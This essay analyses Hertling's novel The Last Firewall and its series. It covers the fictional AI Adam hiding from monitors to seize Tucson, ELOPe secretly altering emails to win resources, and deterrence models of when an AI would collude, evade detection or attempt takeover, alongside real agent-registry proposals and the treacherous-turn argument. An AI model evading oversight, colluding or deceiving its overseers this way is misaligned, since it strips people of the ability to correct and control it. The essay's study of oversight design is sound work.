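# William Hertling's novel The Last Firewall (2013): policing AIs and an attempted AI takeover

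## What happens in The Last Firewall?

*The Last Firewall* is a 2013 science fiction novel by the American writer William Hertling. It is set in 2035, when artificial intelligences (AIs) far more intelligent than people do much of the work in the United States and a human-run institute tries to police them. One AI, Adam, escapes the institute's supervision and tries to take over the world. Catherine Matthews, a nineteen-year-old student who has had a computer implant in her brain since she was a baby, ends up in his way.

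The book is the third of four in Hertling's Singularity series, where "Singularity" means the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. The novels are set about ten years apart. *Avogadro Corp* (2011) takes place in 2015, *A.I. Apocalypse* (2012) in 2025 and *The Last Firewall* in 2035, dates that Hertling confirmed on his blog. Sources disagree about when the fourth book, *The Turing Exception* (2015), is set. Hertling gave the year as 2043 when he announced the book, but Fourmilab's *Books by Hertling, William*, a set of reviews of all four novels, gives 2045, which fits the ten-year pattern better.

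Hertling is a programmer who lives in Portland, Oregon. According to the biography on SureShot Books' page for *The Last Firewall*, he has worked in the technology industry for twenty years, holds ten patents on software and internet technology, and ran an online chat system in 1986 using seven phone lines connected to an Apple IIe. He self-published the novel under the imprint Liquididea Press, and Goodreads dates the first edition to 7 August 2013. In his release announcement, Hertling said the book had taken him more than two years. Soon afterwards, while reading a paperback copy at the beach, he found four paragraphs missing from the bottom of page 151, in the middle of a bar fight. About thirty people already owned that printing, so he posted the missing text on his blog.

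Hertling advises newcomers to start with *The Last Firewall*, since every novel in the series tells a complete story. Fourmilab recommends reading them in order. Two of the main characters have a good deal of history from the earlier books, and most of the institutions in this third book exist because of what those two men did.

### The two earlier novels

The series begins with *Avogadro Corp*, in which David Ryan is a senior developer at a Portland internet company that Hertling describes as a thinly disguised Google. Ryan's project, the Email Language Optimization Project (ELOPe), is a program that reads a draft email and suggests wording more likely to get the sender what they want. It tailors its suggestions to the recipient, based on how that person has handled other people's messages. In trials, the altered emails persuade even members of the project team who know the program has changed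 the text. But ELOPe uses so much computing power that the executive in charge of the mail servers tells the team to reduce the load or stop using his servers.

Ryan can't make the program faster, so he uses it to win the argument. In one night, he gives ELOPe access to all of Avogadro's internal email, lets it change messages without telling anyone, and sets it the goal of defending and advancing the ELOPe project. Five thousand servers soon arrive from other divisions. Staff who look too closely lose access to their accounts or follow false leads, and the company orders upgrades to its offshore data barges for no apparent reason. Gene Keyes, an employee who trusts only paper, pieces together the discrepancies from printouts while the rest of the company is on holiday. According to Fourmilab, no one knows whether ELOPe is conscious, and the answer makes no difference to how well it gets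 its way.

By 2025 ELOPe has become mostly a benefactor, though the public still does not know it exists. Mike Williams, one of its creators, runs it as a separate company, and Avogadro's chief executive has become president of the United States, no doubt with some help from the program. The next catastrophe begins with Leon Tsarev, a bright high school student whose uncle Alexis writes criminal software for the Russian mob. Alexis's botnet, a network of hijacked computers he controls remotely, has shrunk, and his employers threaten to kill him unless he restores it. They then find Leon and pressure him too. Leon knows more about biology than about computer viruses, so he writes a virus that evolves. It takes useful code from the systems it infects, much as bacteria pick up genes from one another, and the variants that spread and defend themselves best crowd out the rest.

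Leon calls the virus Phage. His uncle releases it on the five thousand machines left in the botnet, and by the time Leon wakes up the next day, nearly every networked device is running only Phage. Phones, door locks and vehicles stop working, and fires spread in New York because the fire trucks can't move. Copies of the virus then begin to cooperate, roughly as single cells once joined into bodies, and at some point the combined system becomes conscious. It grows into a society of AIs, several of which take over humanoid robots.

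The war between these AIs and humanity ends with a shutdown of the network. Hertling explained how this works in a blog post about the book's technology. Avogadro has given away routers for so many years that it is effectively the world's only supplier, and one master password opens all of them. Characters in the later novels call the aftermath the "Year of No Internet". ELOPe is also gone, and nobody in the third book recovers it, which at least one Goodreads reader regretted.

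### The world of 2035

Ten years later, people have rebuilt the network and AIs exist again, this time with safeguards. Mike and Leon, who between them caused both earlier crises, now run the Institute for Applied Ethics, founded after the war to work out how humans and AIs can live together. (Apple Books' blurb for the novel shortens the name to "Institute for Ethics".) An AI needs a licence from the Institute to run at a given class of capability, and its privileges depend on its reputation score, which tracks how much others trust it. The strongest licensed AIs, Class IV, are about a thousand times as intelligent as a human.

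There is one AI for every ten people, according to the book reviewer Mal Warwick, and AIs drive eighty percent of the world economy. Half of the population has no job. Poverty has still disappeared, according to a reader on LibraryThing, because a tax on AIs' earnings pays everyone a stipend, with more for people who study or volunteer. Many people fill their time with videos and games. They are comfortable, but many hate the robots that do their old jobs. The People's Party, led by an ambitious anti-AI politician, has turned this resentment into a movement, and its opposition is beginning to move from the legislature into the streets.

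Most young people and many older ones also have a neural implant, a graphene device in the brain that connects them directly to the network. The implants are very convenient, but intruders can hack them like any other device on the network. Hertling includes some playful details about venture capital. Sand Hill Road, where Silicon Valley's venture capitalists keep their offices, has become a wasteland, and Brad Feld, a real venture capitalist, appears early in the novel as a minor character.

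According to Fourmilab, the Institute has two fears. The first is that an AI will escape the limits of its licence. The AI of 2025 was weak by the standards of 2035 and had no idea what it was doing, yet it nearly ended technological civilisation within a day. The second is that the Institute will lose its authority. The public tolerates machines cleverer than itself because they have made it rich, and the Institute's authority would end if the People's Party persuaded enough voters that this was a bad bargain.

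### Cat's flight and the Institute's investigation

The novel cuts between several groups of characters in very short chapters, starting with Catherine, known as Cat. Warwick noticed that the text is inconsistent about whether she is nineteen or twenty. When she was an infant, years before implants went on general sale, doctors put one in her brain to stop life-threatening seizures. The Goodreads reader Dario gives the same account and adds that the procedure was experimental. Neither he nor Warwick names a designer, and both treat the implant as a medical treatment with an unforeseen result.

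As a result, Cat has abilities that no one else has. She can see the streams of data that run between other people and the network, and she can cut them. She can also use huge amounts of bandwidth and act directly on other people's implants. Warwick quotes a line from the novel: "People were not supposed to be able to do what Cat could do." At the start, she knows only part of what she can do. She is a student in Portland who is interested in karate and meditation and worries mostly about boyfriends.

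Then she comes across a group of men attacking an unarmed robot. She uses her implant to defend it and kills the men, without meaning to or knowing that she could. She becomes a fugitive and travels from Portland to Tucson, Arizona.

Life on the run makes her rougher. She plans to rob a jewellery store, and styles her hair with a paste of cheap soap to blend in with the customers. She destroys a second robot without knowing that it has a backup copy, and she hurts or endangers a fair number of bystanders. A LibraryThing reader who had liked her for defending the first robot came to dislike her more than any other character, because she seems to have no qualms about what her implant lets her do to people.

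The paragraphs missing from the paperback show how Cat uses her powers in a fight. She is inside a bar with a rocket launcher, and a robot outside is attacking her through her vision, so looking at it is dangerous. Instead, she taps the street and security cameras, builds a three-dimensional wireframe in her head, works out where the robot must be, and aims through the window. The rocket leaves the bar at two hundred miles per hour and turns hard towards its target, but the wireframe blurs at the crucial spot and the rocket veers into a neighbouring building. The robot addresses her by her full name, says that it is a "military-grade combat bot" and that she is surrounded, and tells her to surrender, adding that nobody wants to harm her. Even at this stage she can lose, because she relies on other people's cameras and an opponent who gets into the same feeds can blind her.

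Meanwhile, Mike and Leon are investigating a series of deaths. By Warwick's count, nearly 700 people around the country have died through their neural implants, which registered unusual spikes just before each death. The victims appear unconnected, and only Shizoko, an eccentric Class IV AI with Japanese citizenship and a speciality in network traffic, sees a link. The Institute sends an enforcement team to investigate, but the team vanishes. Mike and Leon decide to take over the inquiry in person and travel to meet Shizoko.

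The search also leads them to Cat. Leon falls in love with her picture before he meets her, and he is jealous and hurt when she refuses to let him and Mike rescue her. As the LibraryThing reader points out, she has never heard of either man, and for all she knows they have come to arrest her.

### Adam

Adam, an AI who has secretly gained control of Tucson, is behind the deaths. He escaped the reputation system by isolating himself from the global network, where other AIs would have seen what he was doing. Like other AIs in the novel, he resents the limits on what AIs may become, but the others mostly keep quiet because they fear that complaining would lower their reputation scores.

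Reviewers differ on how powerful Adam is. Dario calls him a heavily firewalled Class IV, which would put him level with Shizoko, while Fourmilab describes an adversary far more powerful than the strongest licensed AIs. Both descriptions could be right if Adam stopped keeping to the limits of his class once he was out of sight, which would be the obvious reason for hiding.

The accounts differ more seriously over Adam's dealings with the People's Party, which determine what kind of plot this is. Adam is an AI who wants power, and the party wants to be rid of AIs. Fourmilab presents them as two separate dangers and mentions no link between them. Dario, who reviewed the novel on Goodreads within a month of its release, writes that Adam means to use the party to cause social collapse and bring about an age in which AIs rule. Another Goodreads reader also says that Adam works with his enemies,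 with the aim of removing every barrier to what AIs may know and do. Because these two accounts agree and are more specific than Fourmilab's, the better reading is that Adam uses the party. He can do so while being everything it campaigns against, because its marches and its hatred of the Institute weaken the one organisation whose job is to stop him, and its members need not know whom they are helping.

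The title refers to Cat, whom Hertling describes in his announcement as "the last firewall standing between Adam and his quest for world domination". By the time she reaches Tucson, the Institute's other safeguards have failed. The licences and reputation scores no longer constrain Adam, and the enforcement team is gone. The title also fits her fairly literally. In computing, a firewall inspects traffic between a trusted network and the outside and blocks whatever should not pass, and the first thing Cat learned to do with her implant was to see a stream of data and cut it off.

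### The final battle

The storylines converge when Cat joins forces with Mike and Leon. They also have AI allies, most notably Helena, a formidable fighter whose exchanges with the humans provide relief in several chapters. Even so, they appear outmatched. Adam can out-think all of humanity and its friendly AIs combined, and AIs in this world forecast events by statistically analyzing enormous amounts of data, so he has probably anticipated any ordinary plan. Humans had survived the earlier conflicts partly because they were sometimes unpredictable. This time Mike and Leon go further and augment their own minds, becoming something between a human and an AI, which Cat in a sense has been since infancy.

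The allies attack Adam on the network and on the ground at the same time. They ride in a battle tank and face combat robots, and much of the outcome depends on physical fighting, including Cat's karate. One of the buildings in Tucson is named after Daniel Suarez and Ramez Naam, two novelists whose thrillers about computers and brain implants Hertling admires. Near the end, Cat's chapters switch without warning to first-person narration. She keeps finding new abilities just when she needs them, and the humans finally defeat Adam using her implant and the others' new powers. By the LibraryThing reader's count, more of the named AIs die along the way than named humans, and the survivors spend little time grieving for them.

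At least one reader finished the book unsure whether Adam was gone for good. When the fourth novel opens, Mike, Leon and Cat, who beat him, all have permanent AI augmentation. Cat and Leon have married and have a daughter, Ada, whose own powers are just starting to show.

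## How are AIs policed in the novel, and could such a system work?

The Institute for Applied Ethics has far more AIs to police than its staff could watch. The novel has one AI for every ten people, so a country of 350 million would have 35 million AIs, and the strongest would be far more intelligent than any inspector. The Institute therefore decides which AIs may run and at what level, and leaves most of the monitoring to the AIs themselves.

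### Licences, scores and a baseball bat

An AI that wants to become more intelligent must apply for a licence in the next class up. The only class above Class IV is Class V, which is still experimental. According to Fourmilab, the Institute also makes AIs conform to a set of incentives meant to keep their behaviour in line with human values.

AIs police one another day to day through reputation. They interact constantly and judge each other's behavior, so one that behaves badly can lose privileges before any human notices a problem. Humans seem to live under a similar system. In the Potomac Institute's *Looking at the Edge of the Singularity*, a review of the whole series, Brian Barnett writes that scores for trustworthiness and value to society shape how individuals behave.

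When Hertling announced the novel, he listed among its themes "the repercussions of using online social reputation as a form of governmental control". One repercussion is that the Institute can't tell resentful AIs from contented ones when the resentful ones hide their feelings to protect their scores.

If the scores don't prevent trouble, the Institute can send an enforcement team, like the one that vanishes while investigating the deaths. The last resort is a red baseball bat, kept "anywhere with more than a dozen computers" as a reminder that one person with a stick can start smashing. The passage, quoted by the Goodreads reader Bill Krieger, adds that "They didn't need anything fancy to kill an AI." The bat is partly a joke, and it would only work on an AI that ran solely on the computers in that room. In the previous book, Phage had spread to nearly every networked device on earth, and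 by 2035 even a robot in the street may have a backup copy.

### Why the AIs have no Three Laws

Isaac Asimov's older robot stories had a neater solution. His Three Laws of Robotics, introduced in the 1940s, forbid a robot to harm a human, require it to obey humans, and allow it to protect itself only when the first two laws permit. The laws are built into the robot's mind, so nobody has to watch it.

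Krieger thinks the novel easily refutes this idea. He argues that robots learn much as people do, in ways that are neither linear nor very controllable, so a designer can't count on a rule surviving what the robot learns later. The series also offers a second, perhaps better reason. Phage evolved, so no programmer wrote its mind or had the chance to put a law into it.

Another Goodreads reader says that the trilogy replaces Asimov's laws with three new rules of conduct, but doesn't list them. They are probably the "Trade Guidelines" that Hertling (2010), in *a system of ethics for ai*, drafted while he was working on the second novel. His AIs began as a civilisation of traders who exchanged algorithms, processing time, bandwidth and knowledge, and he derived their ethics from that. In the draft scene, a member of an AI council recites the guidelines in order of priority:

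- **Trustworthiness.** A trade with a trustworthy partner is worth more, because the partner is more likely to honour the terms.
- **Peacefulness.** A trade with a peaceful partner is worth more, because the partner is less likely to spend the proceeds on attacking you.
- **Reputation.** A trade with a reputable partner is worth more, because the partner may use the proceeds for the good of the whole species.

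Under these guidelines, an AI that breaks its word or starts fights gets worse terms from everyone else, but no behavior is forbidden. The guidelines have an advantage over the Three Laws because they can influence an AI whose goals nobody understands, as long as the AI wants something that others can withhold.

The draft also shows a weakness in the reputation system. It defines reputation as contribution to "our species", meaning the AIs, and the council then has to ask whether the guidelines cover dealings with humans at all. Because AIs score each other, the scores measure what AIs value, and they protect people only if AIs have some reason to care how people fare. In the third novel, the Institute's incentives have to provide that reason.

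### Shizoko's licence

Shizoko, the network traffic expert, shows how the score affects an individual. The Institute has twice refused to move him up from Class IV to Class V because his reputation is borderline. Doubts among those who deal with him are enough for a refusal, even without proof that he has done anything wrong.

This may be unfair to Shizoko. He is eccentric, and others may distrust an AI because they find it hard to predict. He also notices a pattern of murder that every better-regarded AI has missed, so the score is a poor guide to which AIs are useful. The Institute must also decide how long a doubtful record should count. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which discusses registering real AI agents, describes a trade-off between blacklisting agents that break social or legal norms and deleting old histories so that the market does not stagnate. Two refusals on the same ground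 suggest that the Institute tends to keep counting old records.

### The bargain with the voters

The Institute can do any of this only while voters accept the novel's economic arrangement of mass unemployment in return for a guaranteed income. The growth of the People's Party suggests that the income alone has not won their consent.

The same bargain limits how hard the Institute can punish. AIs drive eighty percent of the economy, and a tax on their earnings pays the stipends. Revoking one licence costs the public almost nothing, but revoking a tenth of them might cut economic output by about eight percent, on the crude assumption that all AIs produce equally. That would be a severe recession in a country where half the voters live on the stipends. An AI acting alone has reason to fear the Institute, but a large group acting together could reasonably expect it to hesitate before punishing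 them.

### A simple test of the design

The logic of the system fits a standard model of deterrence. An AI complies as long as

p × L > G

where p is the chance that others detect the cheating, L is what the AI loses in standing when they do, and G is what it gains by cheating. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that losing its standing would cost an AI 1,000 units and that some forbidden act would gain it 200. The AI then complies whenever the chance of detection is above 20 percent.

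Mutual surveillance makes that easy. Suppose ten other AIs deal with this one regularly, and each has only a 20 percent chance of noticing and reporting the act. If they watch independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent.

| Situation | Chance of detection | Expected loss | Gain | Does the AI comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent watchers | 89% | 893 | 200 | Yes |
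| Eight of the ten agree to stay silent | 36% | 360 | 200 | Yes |
| Nine of the ten agree to stay silent | 20% | 200 | 200 | No longer has a reason to |
| The AI has no watchers | 0% | 0 | 200 | No |

The design resists collusion better than one might expect, since in this example a conspiracy has to include nine of the ten watchers. But this assumes the watchers are independent. If they share a flaw, or one AI controls several of them, ten watchers may be no more effective than one.

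Hiding is much easier than recruiting nine accomplices, and Adam hides by cutting himself off from the global network. The Institute could have guarded against this by automatically revoking the standing of any AI that dropped out of sight. That would help only if somebody could also find the AI's hardware and switch it off.

The third way to defeat the system is to take over, which leaves nobody able to punish the winner. Suppose a takeover is worth 10,000 units to an AI, and the others always catch a failed attempt and impose a penalty of 1,000 units. With a 5 percent chance of success, the AI expects to gain 500 and lose 950, so it behaves. With a 10 percent chance, it expects to gain 1,000 and lose 900, so it has reason to try even though detection is perfect.

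A good reputation can itself increase the temptation. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that earns fees on the business its reputation attracts. At any time it can steal part of that business instead and start again with a damaged or new identity. Leaving aside the cost of good service and of tying up a deposit, its immediate gain from stealing is

(θ − f − κ)v − R

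where v is the amount of business that others entrust to it, θ is the share it can steal, f is the fee it would have earned honestly, κ is the deposit it forfeits per unit of business, and R is the cost of starting again. Take invented values of 0.5 for θ, 0.1 for f, no deposit and 20 for R. An agent handling 40 units of business would lose 4 by stealing, while one handling 100 would gain 20. A deposit of 0.3 per unit turns the second agent's gain into a loss of 10.

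An agent may still stay honest when cheating would bring an immediate gain, because honesty preserves its future earnings. But a better reputation increases both what an agent would lose by cheating and how much it could steal. The Institute needs licences as well as scores because, in the model, R would be close to zero if an AI could easily drop a bad name and return under a new one. A licensing office that has a record of every AI makes such a fresh start difficult.

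### What reputation can still do

The model explains why most AIs in the novel behave. Among millions of AIs of similar strength, none could expect to defeat all the others, so a takeover would have almost no chance of success. The remaining temptations would be ordinary ones that a loss of standing can outweigh. Human traders have relied on the same mechanism from the medieval Champagne fairs to eBay. Law-abiding AIs also have a strong reason to report a rogue, since the People's Party would blame all of them for the rogue's actions.

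On this view, the classes matter more than the scores because they keep AIs roughly equal. That would make the Institute right to refuse Shizoko, but a borderline reputation was an odd reason to do so. A Class V AI would upset the balance whatever its reputation, and an AI planning to betray everyone would take care to keep its reputation spotless.

The system that *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes for real agents has the same strength and the same flaw as the novel's. Agents that have earned little trust face strict limits, such as caps on the value of their transactions and mandatory oversight, while agents with high reputations work with minimal intervention. An agent could inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, so the paper suggests replacing the single score with signed credentials for particular kinds of work. This would at least stop an agent from using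 a thousand easy translations to qualify for managing money.

### Would it work on today's agents?

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation cannot govern agents built on language models, the kind of AI behind current chatbots. They list eight conditions that a reputation system needs. The agent must keep one identity, behave consistently and meet the same partners again. Both the agent and the community must remember what happened. Others must be able to see the agent's behaviour and learn from its punishment. Losing reputation must harm the agent, and a new identity must be hard to obtain.

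Hertling's AIs meet most of these conditions. They have lasting names, memories and ambitions, and they fear losing their standing. Adam defeats the system by hiding his actions from others, which removes only one of the conditions.

Today's agents fail on many more. A company can replace the model underneath an agent while keeping its name and rating. A new prompt can change its behavior. Operators can wipe its memory and attackers can poison it; Hu and colleagues cite one attack that planted false memories with a success rate of 98.2 percent. An agent with a bad reputation can return as an identical copy within seconds. Hu and colleagues would rather tie an agent's identity cryptographically to its exact configuration, so that any change resets its reputation, then monitor it in real time and stop it automatically when it deviates.

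Hu and colleagues make a strong case about identity but a weaker one about punishment. They trace all eight conditions back to having a body that persists and suffers, but deterrence needs only someone who chooses the behaviour and expects to lose by it. For most agents now in use, that is the company or person running them. Hu and colleagues reply that this responsibility weakens as agents delegate to other agents, and disappears when an agent has no owner. That is a fair worry about the future, and it describes Hertling's 2035 quite well.

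ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025, already provides some evidence from practice. It lets anyone register an AI agent on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and lets others post feedback about it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that most of the registered identities are placeholders rather than working agents. A single feedback record is enough to fake a reputation, and it costs about a quarter of a cent on one network and five and a half cents on the most expensive of three. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), whose counts run to 1 September 2026, found 505,567 pieces of feedback from only 21,872 addresses. On one network, a single address had written all the feedback.

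This is the easiest form of collusion, since one person can play all ten watchers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends the obvious fix, which is to tie each rating to a real transaction, such as a completed payment. The Institute starts from a better position because it knows which AIs exist.

### How current rules compare

Hertling wrote the novel more than a decade before the current American laws on advanced AI, so any comparison with them is the reader's. The three closest state laws all place their duties on developers. According to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in the trade publication The Paypers, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in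 annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

None of these laws licenses or scores individual AIs. That is sensible for now, because a company can pay a fine and change its product whether or not the AI cares about its reputation. In the novel, though, Shizoko is a citizen of Japan who applies for his own licence, so a law that fined developers would have nobody to fine for what he did.

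Proposals to identify individual agents resemble the Institute a little more closely. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a plan by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for tiered registration modelled on corporate law, in which basic registration gives each agent a unique identifier. The European Union already requires providers to enter high-risk AI systems in a database before selling them. But *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that the entry does not control what a system does once it is running, and that the requirement probably does not cover most agents.

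In the United States, Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. He also wants agents to act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. The registry is the closest of these ideas to a reputation system, though it would presumably sort agents into listed and unlisted, while the novel's system keeps a running score. Identifying agents is a simpler problem, but the intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for doing so, as reported in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

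Estonia has gone further with a narrower idea, announcing in June 2026 that it would give AI agents ID numbers so that people would not have to hand a bot their entire digital identity (Stan, 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, explained that the plan extends Estonia's existing system for delegating authority and grants agents no new rights or legal personhood, although some headlines had suggested it would give bots legal rights.

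By October the government had cut the plan back to one agent per person and left out companies at first. The draft links each agent's code to a person in a shared register, where officials can check whom an agent is acting for. Experts still warned that the plan could create security risks and miss its goals, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). The code is useful for finding the person behind an agent that has misbehaved, but it would be little help against an agent like Adam, who has no such person behind him and would never present his code.

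## What does the novel say about AI takeover, and does it hold up?

Adam's plan works only if several claims about AI are true. An AI must be able to outgrow its supervisors without their noticing, and it must gain something by seizing one city and controlling what people there can find out. It also needs human helpers, and Adam looks for them in a movement that hates AIs. The ending also assumes that people can defeat such an AI only by becoming partly machine themselves. The claim about escaping supervision holds up well, but the claim about enhancement holds up rather badly.

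### Growing out of sight

One character asks how Adam can do any of this when the Institute exists to stop AIs harming people. In the answer, which a Goodreads reader copied out, Leon says nobody can simply program an AI never to injure a human, and Helena adds that such a rule would need definitions of "human" and "injury". Mike explains that AIs learn how to behave much as babies do, and that people copy the best AIs. The reputation system is meant to keep teaching them, but "social pressure sometimes fails to create a properly socialized being".

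According to Mike, Adam simply turned out badly. A year later, in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more worrying possibility, the "treacherous turn", in which an AI only seems to have turned out well. A weak AI with bad goals has good reason to cooperate, since its makers would otherwise shut it down or change it. It cooperates until it is too strong for anyone to stop, and then it strikes. A friendly AI would behave just as well in the early years, so people can learn very little from good behaviour about which kind of AI they have.

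Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 AIs are treacherous and all 1,000 behave perfectly for a year. Traitors still make up 1 percent of the AIs that behaved well, the same share as before the year began. If five traitors slip up and the Institute removes them, the share falls to about half a percent, but the remaining five are the better liars. Copying the best-performing AIs could then multiply one of these traitors.

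Adam escapes observation, while the AI in Bostrom's "treacherous turn" behaves well under it, so the two don't quite match. The resentful AIs who keep quiet are closer to Bostrom's AI, though most of them may be harmless, as most resentful employees are.

Adam's method also has a drawback. A growing mind needs computers, electricity and something to learn from, and an AI that leaves the global network has to find all of these nearby.

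### Why take a city?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) why an AI might seek such things whatever its purpose. His example is a robot built only to play chess. It has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess, and a reason to break into other machines, because more computing power would improve its game. Nobody has to program in either behaviour, since both follow from the goal of winning at chess. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them to appear unless designers deliberately counteract them.

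An AI like that would gain a lot by taking over Tucson, which has computers, power, robots and a large population with network connections in their heads. In a blog essay in late 2014, Hertling listed several ways an AI might deliberately harm people without open war, including controlling the information they see, killing particular people who threaten it, and extorting services. An AI that ran the network in a city full of implants could control what nearly everyone there sees at once. Hertling takes this seriously because he thinks losing one's free will is almost as bad as dying.

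But a city is a poor place to hide. Hertling points out in the same essay that city dwellers have about three days' supply of food and may depend on computer-controlled pumps for water. Tucson pumps much of its water hundreds of miles from the Colorado River. Trucks have to keep arriving and people have to keep phoning their relatives, so Adam must either make the city look normal to the whole country or finish quickly. He also leaves evidence outside Tucson, since the deaths that bring Mike and Leon into the case happen all over the United States.

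ELOPe managed its takeover much better in *Avogadro Corp*. It occupied no territory and got its servers by rewording emails, and ten years later the public still didn't know it existed. ELOPe is also the series' best illustration of Omohundro's argument, though an imperfect one. David Ryan told it to defend its own project, whereas Omohundro would expect a program that capable to start defending itself without being told to.

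### Borrowed anger

Adam's use of the People's Party is believable up to a point, since its members can help him without knowing it. But he can't easily control what an angry movement does next, and people who have brought down the Institute because they hate AIs are likely to start switching AIs off.

Something similar happens in the sequel, *The Turing Exception*. According to Fourmilab, the United States reacts to Adam by banning all but weak AIs that obey every human command. Since AIs run most of the economy, the ban causes an economic disaster that kills a substantial part of the population. The social collapse Adam wanted comes after his defeat, and AIs are among its victims.

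### What Adam wants

Omohundro and Bostrom both argue that an AI could be dangerous without being angry. Fourmilab quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that an AI need not hate people to destroy them, because it could have another use for their atoms. Adam, by contrast, resents the limits on AIs and has a very human wish to rule. A LibraryThing reader understood his frustration but found him the least interesting of the three main AIs. A Goodreads reader, apparently referring to Adam, compared him to a Bond villain and wanted to know more about his motives.

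Adam's grievance makes the danger look easier to manage than it may be. If only bitter and ambitious AIs try to take over, the Institute could look for bitterness or treat AIs better. It might even have satisfied Adam with a Class V licence. Neither approach would work on Omohundro's chess robot, which has no grievance and whose only goal is chess.

Hertling's version has some merit, though. Omohundro's argument is about agents that pursue a goal consistently, and a mind that learns as a child does may be less consistent. An AI that grew up in a society obsessed with reputation could well come to care about status for its own sake.

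### Do the heroes earn their victory?

The novel doesn't define exactly what "a thousand times as intelligent" means, but the battle depends on it. If it means thinking a thousand times faster, a Class IV AI has about six weeks of thinking time in an hour of fighting, and Adam is probably well beyond Class IV. Cat's side is sensible to fight partly on the ground, where a faster mind can't make its robots and tanks move a thousand times faster.

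The series' older explanation for human victories, that people are unpredictable, is better than it sounds. Suppose that the attackers can enter the city by any of *n* routes and Adam can guard *k* of them. If they choose by rolling dice, their chance of getting through is

1 − k/n

however clever he is. With five routes and two guarded, they get through 60 percent of the time. But the formula also shows the limit of the trick. An opponent with enough robots to guard all five routes will stop them every time, and he doesn't need to predict anything. Randomness protects the weaker side from being outwitted, but it does nothing about being outnumbered, and Adam holds a city.

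Cat is a better answer. The AIs' forecasts depend on past data, and there is none on anyone like her. Hertling also sets this up fairly, since Cat can see and cut data streams from the beginning. If she had won with that ability alone, the ending would be hard to fault. Instead she keeps gaining new powers just when she needs them, a device that a LibraryThing reviewer thought Hertling overused. A Goodreads reader complained more broadly that humans repeatedly work out things that far more intelligent AIs miss. Shizoko's discovery of the murders is an exception, but the complaint is fair for the second half of the book. Adam loses more because the book is a thriller than because of any weakness the story has established in him.

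Enhancement would be a doubtful policy even if it worked. Warwick observes that each of the first three novels centres on one exceptional human, and no government can plan on having such a person. Cat is also a safety problem, because she killed several men before she knew she could, and no institute has tested her judgement or limited her class. Another Goodreads reader asks whether people who become ten or ten thousand times smarter should be in charge, and what would stop them if the answer were no. The Institute faces the same question about AIs, and turning Mike and Leon into something like AIs doesn't answer it.

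### "By what right?"

John Walker, who wrote Fourmilab's reviews, thinks the book raises a deeper question than who wins. He accepts that failing to control a superhuman AI could end humanity. The usual remedy is to keep AIs under human control however intelligent they become. But Walker calls it slavery to keep intelligent beings subordinate and forbid them to act on their own priorities. He wonders how people will respond when one of these AIs asks what right they have to do this.

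"Slavery" is too strong a word for the condition of the AIs of 2035, who earn taxable incomes. Shizoko even has a nationality and can apply for promotion. But they lack the freedom to grow without permission. Whether that wrongs them depends on whether they have interests of their own, and intelligence alone doesn't prove that they do. A program could analyse network traffic superbly without caring what happens to itself. Hertling's AIs plainly do care what happens to them, so within the novel Walker's question deserves an answer.

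The best answer relies on human ignorance rather than any human right to rule. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic asks its Claude AI models to put safety first when their aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Its reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Similarly, a health officer may quarantine healthy travellers who have done nothing wrong because nobody can yet tell them from the sick. Most people accept this if the quarantine is short and mild and ends with a test.

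The problem with the test is that, if Bostrom is right, no amount of good behaviour can prove that an AI is safe, so a safe AI could wait forever to pass. The people who control it also profit from its work in the meantime, so they have little reason to hurry. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem in its constitution for Claude. It says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases, and it admits that Claude, unlike an employee, can't quit and isn't paid.

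Walker's objection means that the overseers owe the AIs a serious effort to find a way to check their values directly, and a statement in advance of what evidence would be enough. The Institute gives Shizoko neither when it turns him down over what others think of him. Still, the objection doesn't show that oversight is wrong now.

### What Hertling fears

Hertling doesn't consider a robot war the most likely danger. He has given two interviews to Nikola Danaylov's podcast about the singularity and joined its round table with the novelists Greg Bear and Ramez Naam, where one topic was possible conflict between humans and AI. The first interview, recorded in November 2013, covered whether an AI apocalypse was plausible, whether AI would improve suddenly or gradually, and the prospect of longer, healthier lives, according to Danaylov (2015) in *William Hertling*. In the second, in 2015, they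 discussed a kill switch for the internet, the need to create human-level AI, and whether AI or humanity was the greater threat to human survival.

His written opinions from between the two are more definite. In the 2014 blog essay, Hertling doubts that an AI would improve itself to vast superiority within hours or months. He argues that a modest AI could still do enormous harm because it can act in so many places at once, for example by tripping every circuit breaker where a person could trip only one. He thinks accidents are much more likely than deliberate attacks, and asks how many people would freeze if home heating failed one winter, or go hungry if driverless trucks stopped. He also argues against waiting for stronger AI before discussing precautions, which he compares to putting off building asteroid defences until an asteroid is on its way.

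By that standard, the second novel describes the more realistic disaster, because Phage wrecks the world's machines before it understands what it is doing. Adam deliberately tries to take over, which Hertling considers less likely.

In a March 2014 essay on Danaylov's site, Hertling wrote that both the potential benefits and the risks of AI were high. He suspected that early strong AIs would grow and learn much as humans do, and that start-ups would specialise in educating them. Mike's comparison of AIs with babies seems close to Hertling's own view.

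### The Turing Exception

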